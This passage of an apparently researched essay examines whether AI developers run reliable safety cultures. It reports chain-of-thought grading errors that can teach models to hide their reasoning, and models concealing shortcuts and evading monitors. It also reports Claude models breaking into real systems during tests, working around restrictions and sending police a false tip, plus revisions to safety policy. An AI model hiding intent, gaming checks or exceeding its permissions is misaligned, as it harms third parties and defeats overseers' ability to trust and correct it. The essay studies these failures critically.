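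Safety climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Beus and colleagues suggest this may be because the climate changes or new technology alters the work. Both happen quickly at AI companies, so a survey from last year may be of little use for judging the models a company is building now.

Most workplace injuries are also very different from disasters. The Columbia investigators thought NASA's shop-floor safety practices were effective but its system for judging the safety of the whole shuttle was badly flawed. An AI company could likewise have excellent habits for handling small bugs but poor ones for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to use.

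### Arnold's argument about stopping

Plans such as Bowman's assume that a developer will follow its own procedure every time. Raymond Arnold (2023), in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, argues that this assumption needs far more attention. At each step, someone has to ask whether the next system is safe to run, and an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility. Arnold thinks everyone with power in the company, including the engineers whose ideas it depends on, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. He expects a company without this shared commitment to cause a catastrophe.

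He gives several reasons why it is hard. Engineers who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around slow procedures, especially if earlier safety rules wasted their time. The signs that it is time to stop may be subtle, and people are slow to notice things that would ruin their plans. A manager who orders a pause then has hundreds of employees with nothing to do, some of them worried about losing their jobs. They may press for work to resume, or take what they know to a less careful competitor.

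Arnold draws on evidence from other fields but acknowledges that it is thin. He was struck by how few examples of high-reliability organisations he could find. A group of five hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety failures after eight years of work on its management and culture. Arnold isn't sure whether to believe the figures or exactly what they measure. Even if they are right, they are discouraging, because the work took eight years in a field where staff can see when a patient is harmed and badly want to avoid it. An AI company that began a similar effort when Arnold wrote would finish in 2031.

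Arnold also compares AI companies with laboratories that study dangerous germs. A former lab worker told him that staff tried to get away with as little safety work as possible, while managers argued for putting their labs in the least demanding safety category. Arnold also thought a lab leak had probably caused the Covid pandemic. Many scientists dispute this, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If even heavily regulated labs behave as his source described, AI companies with fewer rules have little reason to do better.

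The evidence supports Arnold's claim that a good safety culture takes years to build, but new staff on aircraft carriers can learn an existing one much faster because experienced petty officers move from ship to ship and teach them. AI companies have no such veterans, since nobody has spent twenty years running systems like theirs safely. This is a good reason for them to follow Arnold's advice to stay small until they are confident in their culture.

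A commenter on Arnold's earlier post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* warned against copying other industries too closely. Checklists work in aviation and medicine because people understand those fields well. If AI researchers have to follow burdensome rules that don't fit their work, they will probably learn to ignore them and come to see violations as normal. The commenter still thought AI companies should copy the habit of reporting errors without fear of punishment.

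### What high-reliability engineering relies on

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued that AI developers would succeed if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions. He wanted them to write hundreds of pages on how AI should behave in each kind of use and how much error to accept. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, explains why he disagrees in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). He used to work as a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and part of a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. The table compares a part like the probe's with the kind of AI he worries about, one that could start and run a company by itself.

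| What engineers rely on | Part of a solar probe | An AI that runs a company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing exactly what it should do | Deliver a set measurement within set limits of error | Nobody knows, because it is valuable for thinking of things that nobody else has |
| Knowing the conditions it will face | Heat, radiation and vibration that engineers can estimate | A world that AI may have changed greatly |
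| Understanding how it works | Engineers can predict its performance from its components | Nobody can yet do this |
| Tests that check this understanding | Laboratories can imitate many of the conditions | No safe test gives the AI a real chance to take power |

Engineers also need careful builders and an organisation that investigates its faults. An AI company could have both and still lack everything in the table. Nobody could test the probe part near the sun, but it worked the first time because its builders understood it well enough to know what would happen there. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that powerful AI will have to work the first time, so he thinks developers need the same kind of understanding. He doesn't know how they could get it, and he doubts that today's companies have the ability, culture, time or desire to do such work.

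He says gradual progress wouldn't solve this problem. Someone who fears that a large nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains little from setting off one a tenth as powerful, then one two-tenths as powerful, and so on. The comparison is slightly unfair, since physicists could measure each explosion and check the results against their theory, but his point is that they would need the theory to do so.

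Byrnes's readers suggested less ambitious uses of engineering methods. One proposed making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as succeeding 99.99% of the time at certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes replied that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in the rain. As an example, he noted that after years of work, nobody has built a language model that users can't trick into breaking its rules. Another reader recommended the methods of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which engineers specify the outcomes they must prevent and the situations that could lead to them. This seems more practical than describing everything an AI should do, because a developer can list the computers that a model must never reach without knowing what tasks it will perform.

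A third reader pointed out that a company will run many copies of an AI at once, so it may be able to build a reliable system from unreliable parts, as engineers often do. This would help with occasional errors, but much less with a fault introduced in training, because every copy would have it.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

Rochlin and colleagues found that carrier crews change a proven method only after a unit has shown that a new one works better in practice. When the researchers visited, sailors still manually set the cables that stop landing aircraft. A frontier developer can't be this conservative about its models, since a new one sets a record every couple of months, but it can be conservative about the systems around them. The rules on what a model may access, who may grant exceptions and who can shut it down could stay the same for years while the models change.

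AI developers also have few disasters to learn from. The US Navy began its main submarine safety programme two months after losing the USS Thresher in 1963, and it still teaches its engineers about that loss. AI developers can't safely wait for a similar disaster, but they can study many small failures, such as models cheating on tests or getting round restrictions. These are useful to the extent that they have the same causes as the large failures people fear. Foam strikes on earlier space shuttle flights had the same cause as the strike that led to the loss of Columbia, and NASA could have learned what it needed from them. Nobody yet knows whether cheating by AI models shares its causes with the larger failures in the same way.

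Poor understanding of the technology is the most serious obstacle to applying these lessons to AI. A good safety culture can get staff to report an odd result and managers to wait for an explanation, but it can't provide the explanation. The Navy's reactor engineers had a good safety culture and also understood the physics of their reactors. AI developers' poorer understanding weakens the comparison most when AI first becomes able to take over. Before then, most of the high-reliability habits should be useful.

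A company could find out fairly cheaply whether its staff have these habits. An outside group could run an anonymous survey at each frontier developer every few months, with the same questions about management's commitment and what happens to people who raise concerns. The research on injuries can't be used to set a passing score, but a sharp fall at one company would be worth investigating, perhaps by assessors who already work there.

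Such a survey will miss more as AI does more of the work, because its questions are about how employees and their managers behave. If AI agents write the code, run the safety tests and summarise the results, much of the company's behaviour no longer depends on its employees' habits. This could help in some ways, because agents don't fear for their careers and a company can keep a complete record of what they do, whereas people leave many accidents unreported. But agents learn from graders. If a grader rewards finished tasks and gives nothing for stopping to report a problem, as the Navy asks even its most junior sailors to do, the company may train its agents to keep working and not report it.

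## Do developers' mistakes become rarer and get caught sooner?

A model may learn to hide its reasoning if a grader can see its chain of thought. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all let graders see chains of thought, mostly by accident, and all three have published some account of this. People can rarely compare the same mistake across three competing developers. This mistake is also a fair test of competence, because avoiding it depends more on care than on scientific insight.

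Researchers knew about the danger before most of these errors. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for its "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

### Three errors at Anthropic

The first case concerned Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's 2025 models. In a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developer's work, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor from revealing harmful information in their chains of thought. This was partly a matter of policy, since the company had no strict rule against such training. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the matter among those on which METR had asked for more detail. Customers were already using the model when METR's questions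 helped Anthropic notice that its own staff had misunderstood one another about how training might make the reasoning harder to monitor.

Anthropic moved away from the practice with its next models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so that it could rely more on their written reasoning. In December, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its Opus 4.5 documentation to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

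During training of the next model, Opus 4.6, a technical error let graders see the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes (attempts at a task), mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed and disclosed the error. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a much larger one. A fault in some training tasks had exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks were using a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same fault had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

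If the missed error was about as common in Opus 4.6 as in Mythos Preview, the staff had found one error in Opus 4.6 and missed another that was at least 800 times as common. This is a poor result by the standards of high-reliability organisations. Anthropic knew about the first error, which violated its stated practice, and had good reason to search for others like it.

The larger error may have done little harm, since a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total doesn't use the model's reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning also went to preference models, AI graders that judge how good a response is, and these could easily have given lower scores for a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete a secret side task without giving itself away.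 The success rate in runs with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected this kind of ability, but a more capable model might have improved anyway.

An error of this kind can also affect later models. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that fixes its graders today may therefore still be training new models on habits that older models picked up from faulty graders years ago.

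Anthropic found other errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Mythos Preview. It judged that these errors posed no serious risk at the model's level of ability, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

### How much checking would have been enough

Researchers at Redwood Research suggested that someone could have caught the 8% fault by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If p is the share of episodes with the fault and n is the number of samples, the chance of finding at least one faulty episode is:

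P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

At two minutes a sample, one person could read 100 samples in an afternoon. Reading 30,000 would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. So the larger error was easy to catch by hand, but catching the smaller one that way would have taken a lot of luck.

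The calculation assumes that the reader samples at random from the whole of training. A reader who looked only at programming tasks would never have seen the 8% fault, because it was in other kinds of task. Sampling before training begins is also less reliable, since staff may not yet have the full mixture of tasks. But knowing where faults matter most can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If a fault affected 0.01% of all episodes, and those episodes all fell within the last 1% of training, it would affect 1% of the episodes there, and 300 samples from that part would probably be enough to find it.

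The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time. The Redwood researchers thought poor communication might have been part of the problem, so someone reading the samples might not have known that graders weren't supposed to see the reasoning. If the reader noticed only one in ten exposed chains of thought, the chance of catching the 8% fault with 100 samples would fall from 99.98% to about 55%.

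An automated test can do this better than human readers. It can take a finished episode, change only the chain of thought and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is probably using the chain of thought. Nobody has to read the samples, so checking 30,000 of them is manageable.

The Redwood researchers estimated that noticing the larger error when it affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. They called their account of what had gone wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation, and outsiders do tend to underestimate such work, as Shah argued about the ten people inside a careless company. But even if the process took ten times as long to build, it would take about five months of one engineer's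 time, which a frontier developer can easily spare.

The researchers didn't treat these errors as representative of how well Anthropic carries out its safety work, and thought it tried harder with the more central parts of its plan. They said Anthropic's arguments that its models were safe didn't depend much on reading the models' reasoning, so protecting the chain of thought wasn't one of its top priorities. This is a reasonable defence of the company's priorities, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic said it was following a practice without checking that it was.

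### OpenAI's search of its old training runs

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training has exposed the chain of thought to a grader, then ran it over past training runs. The system found this error in the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI investigated the consequences, concluded that they were probably small, and showed a draft of its account to Redwood Research. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that conclusion but explains why the evidence for it is incomplete.

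One of OpenAI's two lines of evidence was that seeing the reasoning didn't measurably change the graders' scores. Graders that saw it agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions.

The other used a monitorability score, which measures how well someone can tell what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had developed the score in *Monitoring Monitorability*. It stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

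This evidence rules out a large, obvious effect, but Redwood Research was more worried about a small effect on something rare. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so comparing them can't rule out that the chain of thought changed 1% of the scores. The monitorability score might also miss a change in something that models rarely write about.

Redwood gives the example of a model that mentions wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes. The grader marks down those episodes and treats all the others normally. Over time, the model stops mentioning its goal but still has it, and its monitorability score hardly changes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, so only about 1.5 episodes in every 100,000 would need to contain such a remark. (Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a slip in the multiplication.)

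Such a small share could still matter because the training runs are so large. Redwood guesses that training might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If the model's reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, the model would have been trained on up to 1.5 billion tokens under some pressure to hide that reasoning. This might be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning misleading.

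OpenAI had run its own experiments, and all but one put more samples under this kind of pressure than any of the released models had experienced. OpenAI found no substantial change in the features of the reasoning that it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this evidence compelling for those features, but pointed out that a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear faster.

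OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had about the use of these models. Redwood put the chance that the error had taught them to stop mentioning worrying goals at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, a monitor might still catch a harmful action, because the model would probably need to reason about how to carry it out. The greater loss would be that researchers had missed early evidence of misalignment, and that the misalignment could then spread to later models trained on these models' outputs.

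A reader's trust in OpenAI also affects how convincing the account is. Its first draft left out facts that Redwood considered crucial. When Redwood asked, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions but kept some figures secret, including the size of the training run. Redwood thought the argument looked very reasonable if the missing facts supported OpenAI, but not at all convincing if OpenAI had chosen its evidence to reassure people.

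Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one error. Rewarding a model for harmless-looking answers can make its reasoning look harmless too, even if no grader sees the reasoning. Training on older models' outputs can have the same effect. Either might matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, so a developer could eliminate the error and still be unable to trust its models' written reasoning.

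### What Google measured

Google's case happened in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

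*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

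Someone who monitored only the chain of thought would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts, when it was taking 26% more. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end. About 888 of them would have appeared in the chain of thought at the start and 801 at the end, an apparent fall of about 10%. A monitor that searched for the usual words would have shown an even larger false improvement.

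Of the three companies, Google has the clearest evidence of what the error does, because it compared a run with the error to one without it. OpenAI did something similar when it repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant. The size of the effect Google found can't be applied directly to the other companies' models, whose grades may have depended little on the reasoning. But Google's result shows that the effect can be large enough to mislead a developer within a single small run.

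*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes a framework for deciding when training can change a model's chain of thought without making it much harder to understand. Google has also missed problems. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought than any other model available in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet.

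### Incidents on live systems

Training errors may do no visible damage for years. In 2026, several Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems, which tested how quickly developers notice a failure that affects other people. Reports of these incidents overlap, and two of the incidents are easy to confuse.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. In September, it published a much longer assessment of those cases and added a fourth. It published two more reports in October. One, dated October 9, concerned unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The other concerned a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, and the institute published its own account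 that month. The institute's test and one of Anthropic's own cases both involved harmful software and a model called Claude Mythos 5, but they were separate events.

| What happened | Who noticed, and when | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three models broke into outside systems during hacking tests | Anthropic, in a search of its records before July 30 | Stricter test environments and more thorough monitoring |
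| An early version of Opus 4.6 did the same in January | Anthropic, in August, while collecting records for METR | A search of about 481 million transcripts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip in July | Anthropic, with a delay of two months before it detected and reported the tip | No live internet access in internal evaluations |
| Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July | The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test | The institute and Anthropic both investigated, and the institute replayed the test with newer models |

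The four break-ins had much the same cause. An outside partner had built all the tests, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because someone had configured the tests wrongly. As is normal in such tests, the safeguards that usually stop Claude from hacking were off. The seven runs in all each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

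Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then used access gained from one of them to enter a company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

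Anthropic acknowledges that better configuration would have prevented all of this, but it thinks the models should still have behaved better once that protection failed. Its investigators found that the models repeatedly interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. Anthropic already knew of both faults, but its tests before release hadn't shown that they could be this severe. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether the systems were real and no permitted way to succeed.

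### How Anthropic found the fourth case

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) in which it thought a model might have reached the internet during a hacking test. It used AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but the search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found these in August while assembling material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing, and so discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened.

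That delay probably mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the configuration before most or all of the other three cases occurred if it had noticed the January incident within a day. Those cases involved later or more capable models, in tests from the same partner.

Anthropic's next search was about 3,400 times as large. It covered many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training tasks and the records of AI agents that work for other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

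The search found all four known incidents again, which is useful but weak evidence that it was thorough. A search that missed a fifth of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time, and one that missed half would do so about 6% of the time. Any undiscovered incidents may also be harder to recognise than the known ones. Still, after searching too narrowly the first time, the company searched very widely and published the first search's failure, which is good evidence that it was trying to learn.

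### The model's own account

Anthropic also corrected its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures and thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their chains of thought. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should have been more careful about inferring a model's beliefs from what the model said it believed.

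By then the investigators had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that it was on the real internet. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The investigators also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded.

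This makes Redwood's caveat less reassuring. The chain of thought may not have been central to Anthropic's formal safety arguments, but the company still relied on it when it had to explain an incident quickly. Some of its new monitors also rely on a model's reasoning, which they review after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the systems weren't real. Other new monitors, which can block an action while the model is working, reliably caught the behaviour in tests.

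The investigators searched the model's training for a single cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one. Biased reasoning has become less common in Anthropic's newer models. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduces it, and the company suspects that such training explains the improvement.

### The police tip and the British test

The October 9 report described milder incidents in a wider range of settings. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had run into a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

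The false tip went to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It ended up as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police nonetheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their complaint was reasonable, because whoever receives a false tip most urgently needs to know that it is false, and the harm could have been serious if an officer had believed it.

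Outside evaluators can lose control of a model too, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

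### Signs of learning

Both investigations found that newer models behave better. In Anthropic's imitation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. In Anthropic's imitation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was a simulation. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, and nobody yet knows how much. A 30% rate would also be far too high if it applied outside tests.

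The evidence that companies have improved their own procedures is stronger for detecting mistakes than for preventing them. An outside evaluator's questions revealed the Opus 4 problem in 2025. OpenAI later built a tool that can search every training run for the same error, and Anthropic went from searching thousands of transcripts to searching hundreds of millions. Anthropic has also added hacking tests with no permitted solution and based some tests on incidents at other companies. These changes should help with future models as well as the ones that failed.

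The companies made most of these changes only after a fault had affected several models or someone else's computers. At Anthropic, the same type of training error recurred twice after the company had recognised it and changed its practice, the second time on a much larger scale. OpenAI had published research on the danger before it made the mistake itself. This record is poor, because a developer that learns well should need only one error to start looking for others of the same kind.

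It is harder to tell whether mistakes are becoming rarer. Public reports of errors increased between 2025 and 2026, but so did the effort to find them and the amount of work that models do. The delays of two and seven months don't form a trend either, because a false police tip and a break-in during a hacking test are different events that different checks might catch. The larger training error went unnoticed for at least two models, and no one outside the company knows how many smaller errors its staff caught on the first day.

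Redwood Research thinks developers will make more such mistakes as they hand over more of their work to AI agents, which mostly try to do well on whatever someone might check. An agent that sets up a thousand training tasks will probably make sure they run, but it may not hide the model's reasoning from the graders unless someone has told it to. Redwood thinks today's errors are unlikely to have caused serious damage, but that companies that can't reliably prevent similar ones will eventually impose huge risks on everyone.

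### What would settle the question

When a company has only a few serious incidents a year, a drop in the count could easily be due to chance. Suppose it has four one year and two the next. If the underlying rate stayed the same, there would be about a 34% chance that two or fewer of the six happened in the second year. The company would need a much longer record, or a much larger count of minor errors, before a drop was good evidence of improvement.

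The number of errors should also be measured against the amount of activity. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in 481 million, or one in about 120 million. The second rate is thousands of times lower only because the company added transcripts in which an incident was much less likely. A useful figure would be the number of errors per thousand training tasks, or per million hours of work by AI agents with internet access, calculated with the same definition every year.

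To measure whether they catch errors sooner, developers would need to record when each fault began, when someone noticed it and when they fixed it. They should also record who noticed it, because a company whose own checks find most of its faults before training is in a better position than one that learns about them from customers or the police. All frontier developers would have to publish the same kinds of figures, because otherwise the company that searches hardest and reports most would look the worst.

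These records would still leave out the faults that nobody has found. A developer can estimate how many there are by planting faults and seeing what share its staff and monitors catch. Suppose they catch 90% of the planted faults and find 18 real ones. If the real faults are as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 20 in all, and about two remain unfound. The estimate will be too low if the real ones are harder to find, so people who don't run the checks should design the planted ones.

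Anthropic has already done something like this with one part of its training monitor. The monitor flagged about 90% of a set of realistic shortcuts often enough for staff to treat them as a severe problem. In a second test, Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts to disguise shortcuts that the monitor had reliably caught, and it could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of those shortcuts were then flagged too rarely to be treated as severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. It hasn't measured how well its separate check of training tasks works, although that check comes earlier and could stop a fault before it affects a model.

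A single test gives a baseline but can't show improvement. To have a good chance of confirming that its catch rate had risen from 90% to 95%, a developer would need to plant more than 400 faults before the change and as many afterwards. Creating and investigating that many by hand would be impractical, but much of the work can be automated. Developers could start with exposed chains of thought, an easy fault to plant because it may take only one wrong setting in a copy of a training task.

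## Do safety commitments hold when they become costly?

A developer that finds a fault in time must still be willing to act on it, which may mean keeping a valuable model off the market. Most frontier developers have promised to hold back under certain conditions. A company that goes ahead anyway has broken its promise, but a company may also announce that it now thinks the promise was unwise and withdraw it. An open withdrawal may reflect better judgement, or only that the company would now lose more by keeping the promise, though critics tend to call any retreat a broken promise. Many promises are never tested because keeping them never requires a sacrifice, and an untested promise is weak evidence about a company either way.

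### How a safety framework is meant to work

A safety framework should settle hard questions before the developer has a product to launch. The developer picks an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. Staff then test new models against the threshold. If a model has reached it, or staff can't rule that out, the developer waits to train the model further, use it internally or sell it until the safeguards the framework requires for that step are ready.

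At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who can delay a launch include the person most responsible for revenue. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety framework.

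### One threshold at Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, has four capability thresholds, one of which covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Anthropic singles out AI research because progress in it could very quickly bring on all the other dangers. A model reaches the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers found this ambiguous, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

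Anthropic may be close to this threshold. If AI caused more than half of the doubling in pace that METR estimated at Anthropic in October, then AI alone increased the pace by a factor of somewhat more than 1.5. However, METR's range was wide, and its baseline may differ from Anthropic's.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans to test its models' aims systematically, pursue ambitious security research, and try to break its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to find flaws. It must publish a risk report. If the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly complete version and publish comments on it.

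Besides its own plans, Anthropic lists what it thinks every developer should be able to show. At this threshold, a developer should have a strong argument that not even a hostile government or the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. But Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard before going ahead. It promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on its competitors.

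| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to having one | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safety measures are at least as good |
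| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's document doesn't explicitly describe the last situation, but it follows from the others and is probably the most likely one while several companies are within months of each other. Anthropic can then argue that its models add little to a danger that already exists. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors and is supposed to represent the public's interest. Anthropic must also publish its reasons and a comparison with its competitors.

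### The promise that Anthropic removed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy were stricter. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In 2024, it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It now writes of its new recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

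Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation. These reasons closely match the theory of racing, but Anthropic already had competitors and few regulators when it made the promise in 2023.

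The argument that holding back achieves little when rivals go ahead is strongest for misuse. If a rival already sells a model that will help someone build a weapon, withholding a similar model may change little. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a careless rival doesn't make a company's own model less likely to escape. Suppose that five companies each create an independent 4% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 18%, and if one company stops, it falls to about 15%. Each company can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it, but if all five go ahead for that reason, the risk stays at 18%.

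Anthropic never had to act on its promise to pause. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals went on, had "not yet arisen". But that situation may have been getting closer. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident of this. It published the new policy two weeks later. The two events may be unrelated, since a complete rewrite probably took months, but Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was more likely than ever to require a costly pause.

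Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so whether it broke a promise depends partly on what people thought it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to the policy even if it later wanted to abandon it. A critic replied that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company in this way, and that he should hold the company to it. If so, he has good reason to feel misled. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless.

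There is more direct evidence from smaller parts of the policy that did become inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It disclosed both lapses and extended the deadline to six months, partly because hurried tests were worse. In May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive a stricter set of protections. Either change may have been sensible, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a rule at about the time when keeping it would have taken more effort.

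Anthropic also added duties in 2026. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months and maintains a public list of safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the trust can request outside reviews. These duties make it easier for others to see what the company is doing but put much less pressure on it to stop. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought best, but people had valued a promise because any company already has that freedom.

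### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

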